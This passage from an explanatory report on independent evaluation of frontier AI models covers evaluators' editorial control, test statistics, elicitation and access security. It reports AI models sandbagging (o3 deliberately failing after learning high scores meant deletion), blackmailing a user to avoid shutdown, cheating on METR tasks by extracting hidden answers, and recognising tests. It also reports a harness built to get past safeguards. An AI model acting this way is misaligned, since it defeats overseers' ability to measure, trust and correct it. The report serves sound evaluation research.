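### The negotiations over editorial control

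A month before METR's report, Reuters described how companies had tried to control what evaluators publish. The story, which appears in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cites two people familiar with private negotiations. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after Amodei had said that evaluators should be free of it and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

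Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. The terms for new evaluators match the lowest of the three tiers Anthropic announced later that month. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

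A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses, but here a trade secret may also be information about a model's risks. If the company decides what is confidential, it can remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusion from the published report, even though it can't rewrite the conclusion.

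Publication terms also varied between three pieces of work that METR did in 2026, two of them with Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms for one of the three, the test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

| | What the public received | What the company could remove | What the evaluators could say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
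| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | They could not disclose redactions on their own |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August | A report with redactions | Non-public information | They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | A redacted version of a report of about 100 pages | Any non-public information | METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

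The monitoring test had the worst terms for readers because they could not tell whether the summary was complete, whereas Anthropic's heavy redactions came with a warning. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

A company can influence a report without asking for deletions. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract that guarantees editorial freedom does not remove this pressure, because the company still decides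 whom to invite next time.

An incomplete set of records can mislead an evaluator, just as a narrow assignment can. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, they might have written an honest report based on incomplete evidence.

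Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reportedly for improperly sharing information, may have made their colleagues more cautious. A company needs to be able to punish someone who gives away trade secrets, but it can reduce this caution by saying clearly which conversations it allows.

More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, signed the evaluators' September letter on minimum conditions, calling for evaluators to have control over their findings and protection from retaliation. OpenAI also said that month that assessors should control their findings, and that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. But it wanted developers to be able to protect sensitive information, and most of the disagreement is about how much that exception covers.

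### Evidence or verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in her September essay that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, which she calls "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to accept its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She sees three benefits. Companies could learn enough about a rival's safety method to try it on their own models. She writes that they learn such details mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share them privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress than employees do, could help write safety standards. Everyone could also see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

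The last of these benefits matters most for the choice of evaluators. If the evaluator who scored 3 had to publish the tools it used and the number of attempts it allowed, a specialist could see that the test was weak, and there would be less reason to hire the least demanding evaluator. Under a system that publishes only verdicts, that evaluator and the one who got 19 might look equally rigorous.

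McCandlish's second reason for confidentiality is a serious objection to Cotra's first benefit. A detailed account of how a company catches misbehaving agents can make its competitors safer, but one of how AI doubles the speed of research can help them move faster. The evidence in METR's November assessment was an account of the second kind. Anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast should hesitate before demanding that Anthropic publish all of that evidence.

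The argument is much weaker for other kinds of evidence. Publishing the invented developer's figure of 19 would not help a rival train a better model, as long as the report left out the attack code. Cotra herself accepts that evaluators must leave some things out to protect intellectual property. The Hugging Face report, for example, had an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its analysis.

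Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. METR tries to limit this risk with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). These precautions make it safer for companies to show evidence to evaluators, but they don't help readers who never see it.

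In its March review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed whether the redactions were reasonable. It considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, and whether the missing material was important to the conclusions. It could do this because Anthropic had given it the unredacted report. The November redactions do poorly on the last criterion, since they covered most of what METR had found most useful. They might still be justified overall, but readers would have to take that on trust too.

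An evaluator's judgement can be checked in ways other than publication. Anthropic could show the full report to a second, unconnected group and let it state publicly whether it agreed with METR. It could also promise to release the redacted passages after a year or two, when a rival would gain little from them. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Members of Congress could then read the evidence without publishing it, though they might need help understanding it, and the people best able to help may well be at METR.

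### Who pays, and who is available

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it has accepted free tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Tokens are not a fee, and paying full price to test a company's model would waste donations. Still, an evaluator that has planned a year of research around free tokens would suffer if a company withdrew them.

A report can be credible even if the company being evaluated paid for it. Financial auditors take fees from the businesses they audit, but the law requires large public companies to have an audit, and regulators can punish auditors who do the work badly. AI evaluators mostly work without either safeguard. One solution would be for a government to choose the evaluators itself and pay them by charging developers, who then couldn't use payment to reward a lenient report. New York will use a similar charge on large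 developers to cover the costs of the state office that supervises them.

This would work only if there were enough evaluators to choose from. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Two years earlier, it had 20 employees. The shortage gives METR some bargaining power, since a company that replaced it with an unknown firm would have to explain why. But it also means that METR's habits and blind spots affect much of what the public knows about several companies.

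A rule against leaks could make the shortage worse. Reuters reported that negotiators had discussed preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but evaluators who have seen both companies are best placed to notice that one's monitoring is much weaker than the other's. The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work. OpenAI had already accompanied METR's and Redwood's researchers on site during the monitoring test. An escort may do little harm when a researcher is reading code, but it would prevent private conversations with employees.

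Some evaluators used to work for the companies they assess. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI and also worked at DeepMind. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests, and that she considered herself one of its most openly critical employees. Her experience probably helps METR know what to ask for. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. A waiting period before such moves would reduce the temptation, though in such a small field it might also discourage people from becoming evaluators. At the least, evaluators could list their past jobs, investments and current job applications in each report.

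Another objection concerns *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated preventing AI catastrophes as a priority. Several people and funders in AI safety have ties to it. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder closely associated with the movement, before she joined METR. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted her in 2025 and disclosed that Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. People in such a small circle may share assumptions that none of them challenges. Critics can argue either that evaluators may exaggerate catastrophic risks or that they may be too gentle with companies whose leaders share their concerns.

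METR's recent record offers some reassurance on both points. According to thezvi, its researchers had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so the data seem to have changed their minds. METR had also criticised Anthropic's survey methods and said that the company's August report understated the speed of its progress. Knowing where evaluators come from can help readers decide which claims to check first, but it can't show that a measurement is wrong.

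Shared assumptions could still affect what evaluators test. A group that worries mainly about AI escaping human control may do careful work but never test whether a model discriminates against job applicants. More evaluators with different backgrounds would help, as would government bodies that set some of the questions. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, which belongs to a large consultancy, may add variety, although Anthropic chose Faculty too.

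### Researchers without a contract

Unaffiliated researchers avoid most of these problems because they don't need a company's approval to choose their questions or publish their reports. But a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them, because what they do to expose a weakness often looks like misuse.

In March 2024 more than 200 people signed an open letter asking companies to protect independent testing. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* names the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and the journalist Julia Angwin among them. The signatories argued that companies created a "chilling effect" by applying broad bans on misuse to legitimate research. Researchers had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had claimed that The New York Times' attempts to investigate copyright problems in ChatGPT were "hacking". Meta had also threatened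 in its terms to revoke the right to use its latest language model from anyone who used it to infringe intellectual property.

The signatories wanted a *safe harbour*, a promise that researchers who test a product in good faith and follow agreed rules will not be punished for it. The promise needs to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a researcher the company has agreed not to sue can still lose access halfway through a study. The letter also asked for direct channels for reporting weaknesses. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that without them, researchers can make a difference only through "gotcha" moments that embarrass a company in public.

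Suppose a university researcher tries the invented developer's 40 exercises on the public product. The company notices her repeated attempts to write attack code and closes her account after the tenth exercise. She can publish her results from the first ten, but she can't show how the model would have done on the other 30, so the company can fairly call her study incomplete. A tester with a contract would not have this problem. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts.

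Companies reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour could require people to register before they start, stay away from real victims and other people's systems, and report serious weaknesses privately before publishing. An outside body could hear appeals from researchers whose accounts a company had closed. Otherwise the company would be judging the good faith of someone whose findings might embarrass it.

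Companies have mainly offered outsiders bounties, as in the 2023 White House pledges. Bounties pay people to report weaknesses they might otherwise keep quiet about or sell, and usually come with permission to test within certain limits. But the company chooses which weaknesses qualify, and it may attach conditions to publication. A bounty for breaking the filters doesn't protect a researcher who wants to study something else, such as whether the developer's public claims are true. California's SB 53 doesn't protect her either, because its whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees.

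## What a test can and cannot show

Even an evaluator that chooses its own questions and publishes everything it finds may be unable to tell readers that a model is safe. One successful attack shows that a model can carry it out, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because testers can try only a few of the possible prompts, tools and budgets. The invented developer's model solved 3 hacking exercises at first and 19 later, so at least 16 of the exercises it had failed were within its ability all along.

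An ability that a model shows in tests doesn't always have the expected effect in practice. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools slowed software work, contrary to expectations. A criminal with a capable model might also get less help from it than test results suggest.

Tests of how a model tends to behave need even more caution. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it happened. The result shows that the model can blackmail someone under such pressure, but not how often it would do so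 in ordinary work. That July, UK AISI criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended it as a way to show people what the risks look like, and it did that well.

### What 300 clean runs leave open

Suppose testers send the invented developer's product 300 requests for help with an attack, and its filters stop every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each request gets through with probability *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

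(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. A filter that let through one request in 100 would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the testers can rule out only rates of about 1% or higher at 95% confidence. If customers made a million such requests, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures.

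| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. More trials soon become expensive when each is a long task for an agent. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits.

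*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result provides almost no information. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses and testers can run 10,000 trials. The model would pass all of them about 99% of the time. A perfectly safe model would always pass, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. Counting borderline answers as harmful can help, because it raises the harm rate, perhaps enough for a test to detect.

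### Where the assumptions break

The formula requires independent trials. Suppose the 300 runs were 10 requests, each repeated 30 times. If the filter treats each request the same way every time, the testers have learned about only 10 requests, and the bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

The zero results that developers publish can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero or near-zero results from several companies and found that they counted different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these numbers can simply replace *n* in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even harder to interpret, since one failure in 300 also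 rounds to 0%. The paper selected one early document per company, so it can't show how common these practices are.

The trials must also resemble real use, and they are especially unlikely to do so when the danger is misuse. Testers may write 300 varied requests, but an attacker searches for the one that works and can then share it with others. A filter that stops 99.9% of the testers' requests offers little protection once someone has found an exception. Accidents are also hard to sample, because customers give agents unfamiliar files, longer tasks and other agents to work with. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that testers can learn much from their results beyond the settings they tried. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds for agents on multi-step tasks and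 warns against treating them as unconditional safety claims, because audits don't test the assumptions behind them.

Scoring errors also weaken the bound. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs rises to 2%. Selective reporting weakens the bound as well. Suppose the developer tests five versions of its filter in 300 trials each, and publishes only a clean result without disclosing the other four tests. If each version has a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes all 300 trials is about 22%.

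*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for testers who don't want to fix the number of runs in advance. After each run, they update an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a failure they haven't seen before, and they stop when the limit drops below a chosen threshold. The method controls the risk of stopping too early, even if testers have already found some failures. But it assumes that the inputs come independently from one unchanging source, and an attacker who adapts to the filter breaks that assumption.

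### Small samples

Results other than zero are also uncertain. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. The Wilson method, a common way to calculate a 95% interval, puts the true success rate at about 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. The ranges given earlier are wider because they come from a more cautious method, but the two versions' ranges overlap with either method. The testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

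The invented developer's first score of 3 out of 40 has an interval of about 3% to 20%, and the later score of 19, or 47.5%, lies far outside it. The interval accounts for chance but not for poor tools, so more exercises with the same tools would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

### Weak elicitation and broken tasks

An agent's performance depends heavily on its *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when its harness used "compaction", which preserves important information as a long task goes on. A tester whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

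The token budget also affects how well a model scores. When UK AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance on its cyber range improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where testers can measure it. If a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay $2,500 per success. That would be cheap for a criminal group, but a reader who saw only the 2% figure might be reassured. The calculation applies only if failed attempts don't alert the victim.

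Tests of safeguards need strong elicitation too. UK AISI's testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness stored a method of getting past them and reused it across many malicious requests. Without the harness, the testers might have concluded that the safeguards resisted simple prompts and missed what an expert could do. OpenAI adds that testers can also make a problem seem more likely or severe than it is by giving the attack too large a budget. The budget should match that of the attacker the developer is worried about.

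A low score may also have nothing to do with ability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that an ambiguous task or a broken harness can cause a failure. Suppose the invented developer's model refused 10 of the 37 exercises it failed in the first run, and missing files made another 6 impossible. The model would then have tried and failed at only 21. Someone has to read the failed runs to find this out, and a developer that hopes for a low score has little reason to do so.

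### Models that recognise a test

Better tools don't help if the model deliberately fails the test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test from a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. The material given to OpenAI's o3 included a hidden note saying that high scores would lead to deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Testers who looked only at the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

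Models are also getting better at recognising tests. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an evaluator who relied on such disclosures would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

These figures don't show that Opus 4.6 behaved differently when it recognised a test. But if a model recognised 80% of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, only 60 of 300 clean runs would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the testers wouldn't know which 60. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1% to 5%.

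Evaluators can look for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to fail. In its evaluation of GPT-5.5, Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove knowledge from it. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. However, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these runs, compared with 0% of runs without the incentive. The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in this experiment, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat was real, since a model that recognised the test would have a reason to answer honestly.

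*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. That strategy then shapes all the test evidence, which limits how much any number of tests can reveal together. Ten clean results from ten evaluators might provide little more evidence than one. White-box methods or evidence from real use could avoid this limit if the model's strategy doesn't control them.

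O'Brien writes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. He raises the risk that a model with hidden aims might sabotage its own test, but does not say that this has happened.

### Tests that models have outgrown

If the invented developer's next model solves all 40 exercises, testers can be fairly confident that it would solve at least 93% of similar ones. The result doesn't show how well it would do on harder exercises. A later model can't score higher than 40 out of 40, however much more capable it is, so the test can no longer show whether the danger has grown.

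If a model gets a perfect score on a test of a dangerous skill, the company has to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse or that the model won't misbehave on its own, because it can't argue that the model lacks the skill. O'Brien similarly argues that as models reach the ceiling on capability tests, whether they would use their abilities matters just as much as whether they have them. But a model that recognises a test can mislead people most easily about whether it would use its abilities.

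Old test tasks may also leak into training data, or an agent with internet access may find the answers online. OpenAI recommends using private or new tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before attempting it. Keeping tasks private only partly solves the problem. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, so scores can improve without the models becoming safer or more reliable in use.

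### Models that cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different measurements of the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the length is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

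GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its program. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

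| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

All three methods can give misleading results. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The estimate of more than 270 hours is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

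METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its time horizon first appeared to be about 13 hours, but fell to about 6 after human reviewers discounted the successes it got by cheating. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators have to examine an agent's whole run, not only its final answer.

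A model that hides an exploit in its submission has failed the assigned task, but it has also shown some hacking skill and a willingness to break rules. Both matter to an evaluator of cyber risk, so it would be a mistake to record the cheating only as a failure.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. When a model might be able to hide its behaviour, a clean record could mean either that it behaves well or that it conceals its faults. METR says that a traditional test before release can't determine which is true, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

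### The wrong time to test

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The invented developer's engineers began using their model in June, three months before its release. If outside testers received the final version in mid-August, they could not have prevented anything the model did during its first ten weeks of use inside the company.

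Apollo's examples of what could go wrong in that time include a model running without authorisation inside the company and a model tampering with its successor's training. Testing the model alone also can't show whether the company monitors every use of it or how staff respond to a warning.

A company might train a model further after outsiders test an early version, so they would need to test at several points, starting before employees use the model widely. This costs more and requires the company to admit outsiders while it is still making decisions. The need for that access is one of the better arguments for embedded assessors.

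Test results also go out of date after release. Suppose that in October the developer gives its model a better coding tool and relaxes a filter that blocked legitimate security work. The model's name and weights stay the same, but the August results no longer describe what customers can do with it. Users may also discover better prompts or harnesses even if the company changes nothing. Repeating the full evaluation after each change would be impractical, so a more realistic plan would be to rerun a few of the most informative exercises and repeat the whole test if the results change noticeably.

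Monitoring a model after release can provide far more data than a laboratory test, and the data come from real use. But it detects failures only after they happen, and only if the monitors recognise them. O'Brien still recommends stronger monitoring, because evaluation awareness limits what testers can learn before release. He cites a report by NIST, the US standards agency, that found broad agreement on the need for such monitoring but few validated methods for doing it.

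### What a report should state

Embedded assessors may solve some of the timing problem, but they can still run a bad test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised to let evaluators in. The distinction in its title is sound, because an evaluator can sit beside the engineers and read every log without producing anything that supports a conclusion about risk. To produce evidence, the evaluator needs a specific claim and a test whose result would be different if the claim were false.

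Poor access makes good evidence harder to obtain, as Charnock and colleagues argue, but the available methods may be inadequate even with good access. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop held by Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University that many existing practices are ill-suited to agents that act on their own over time. Older tests have problems too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found patterns that undermine the claims people make from them. It recommends, among other things, defining exactly what a benchmark should measure, using statistics to compare models and analysing the models' errors.

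OpenAI recommends that evaluators design each test around the claim it is meant to support. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even if this understates what one of them could do. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker relevant to the claim. A test designed for one purpose can mislead if a company uses it for another. For example, two models might get the same low score in a simple shared harness, which would be a fair comparison but poor evidence that either is safe.

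OpenAI asks evaluators to report the tasks, the tested system, the budget and the elicitation methods. They should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. This is good advice, and following it would expose weaknesses in developers' own tests as much as in outsiders' tests. But the recommendations don't try to settle how to test whether a model is misaligned, and their list of what reports should contain omits the evaluator's relationship with the company.

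The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the September letter that Hinton signed, covers much of what is missing. It asks evaluators to disclose their access, conflicts of interest and the broader terms of their work, and companies to let them share disagreements with other evaluators or company staff.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI evaluation like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A useful report on the invented developer's model could answer these questions in eight statements:

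- We tested whether the model, with its filters off, could complete attacks that take an expert up to eight hours.
- We used the version of 14 August. The company released a later version on 10 September.
- We used 40 exercises, 34 of which had never appeared in public.
- We allowed 20 attempts at each exercise and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Scores were still rising at that limit.
- The model solved 19 exercises, with a 95% interval of 33% to 63%. It had solved 3 in an earlier run with simpler tools.
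- We read every successful run and a random sample of 100 failures. We excluded two apparent successes because the model had cheated, and found signs in 12% of the runs we read that it suspected a test.
- The company did not pay us. It removed the attack code from this report, which did not affect our conclusions.
- New tools, weaker filters or further training could make these results out of date.

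A reader could conclude from this that the August version had substantial hacking skill and that the score of 3 came from a weak test, but not that the model would fail the other 21 exercises with a larger budget or that the September version's filters would stop an attacker.

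## Security risks created by outside testing

Outside testing creates three security risks. The first is misuse of the model. The testers who got the score of 19 ran the invented developer's model without its filters, and anyone who stole their login could do the same. Second, a thief or a rival may get the model, or the company's secrets, through the evaluator. Third, an AI agent under test may leave its test environment and attack people unconnected to the test, which happened several times in 2026.

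### What an evaluator's access could expose

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to map the risks of theft and misuse. Google funded the work, and 39 experts contributed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the result as an access-risk matrix, with a row for each kind of access and a column for each risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably but isn't the main route, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is.

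Suppose an evaluator wants to look inside the invented developer's model to find out whether it deliberately failed some of the 40 exercises. This request falls in the row for reading a model's internals:

| Risk | Rating | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | A rival learns enough about the design to build something similar |
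| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Reading a model doesn't change it |
| Safety bypass | Medium | Knowledge of the internals helps someone get past the safeguards |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Someone uses knowledge of the design in an attack |
| Accidental exposure | High | Someone stores the weights or design where strangers can find them |
| Credential compromise | Medium | An attacker steals a login to the research environment |
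| Access persistence | Not applicable | The matrix gives no route |

The rating for theft is high mainly because this row of the matrix covers the weights. To look for sandbagging, the evaluator needs only the activations that the model produces while it works on the exercises, not a copy of the weights. A company that relied on the matrix without separating the two could cite the much greater risk of sharing weights to refuse a fairly safe request for activations.

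The rating in the last cell looks too optimistic. If the evaluator's login still worked a month after the assignment ended, anyone who had it could keep reading. Hurel and colleagues write that lingering access worsens the threats for every type of access. They call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

In the matrix, permission to change a model's internals has the highest overall risk rating, and ordinary queries have one of the lowest. Queries are still rated high for safety bypass, but any customer can query a released model, so an evaluator's queries add little risk. They add much more if the model is unreleased or its filters are off.

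Few of the paper's real examples involve outside evaluators. The closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, but the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta couldn't get the copies back.

### Deeper access without handing over the weights

The simplest protection is to have evaluators work at the developer's offices. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called this format "preferred but currently unfeasible". But by the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research were testing OpenAI's monitoring this way, on company devices that "never left the premises", as Reuters reported. This makes it hard to take copies of anything, but the evaluators have to travel, and the company can see which records they open and which tests they run.

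A secured remote environment lets evaluators work from their own office while the model stays on the developer's servers. If the environment is "no-export", they can see results but can't download the model or its data. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when it lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. A *secure enclave* seals off part of a computer so that even the machine's operator can't read what is inside. The trial of secure hardware by Anthropic and UK AISI used only small systems, so for now evaluators of frontier models mostly have to accept that the company can watch their tests.

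Limiting how much data can leave the testing environment is a strong defence against theft of a model's weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and only 100 megabytes could leave each day, copying them all would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An evaluator could still take out scores and short transcripts every day.

The third option is a narrow query interface built for one task. The developer could let the evaluator submit an exercise and get back only a probe's estimate of whether the model was deliberately underperforming. Very little could leak, but the evaluator could ask only the questions the developer had foreseen, and would have to trust that the interface returned the true values.

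None of these methods protects a secret that a person can remember, and a valuable training technique might fit in two sentences. The protections against an evaluator taking it to a rival are mostly contracts, screening and limiting people to the information they need. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logins that expire automatically, which take little effort to set up and would keep evaluators from retaining access after an assignment ends.

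### Two break-ins at METR

Evaluators can have weak security themselves. In an August 2026 post, METR (2026) described two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no spending limit and no bill to alert METR. METR was also used to seeing its own tests consume huge amounts of credits.

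In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. At about the same time, a flaw in one of METR's public tools made some unpublished data accessible in principle. METR had mistakenly put some outputs from restricted models in the database, which was supposed to contain nothing sensitive. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

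METR keeps sensitive work separate from everything else, which limited the harm from a break-in in March. The attackers broke into the machine of a researcher who had no access to unreleased models, so the key they stole gave them only what a paying customer could buy. If the key had opened a model without safeguards, they might have had three weeks to plan attacks with it. In May the separation failed because somebody had put data in the wrong place, and METR was partly lucky that an honest researcher found the flaw.

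This is the account of METR itself, which changed some wording after showing the post to companies it works with. But METR disclosed embarrassing details, including that it took the faulty tool offline and then restored it without noticing the flaw. It has since hired a security lead and added monitoring for unusual use of its keys. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford this. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access. This is reasonable, but it could shut out small organisations unless developers or governments lend them secure equipment.

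### Agents that left the test

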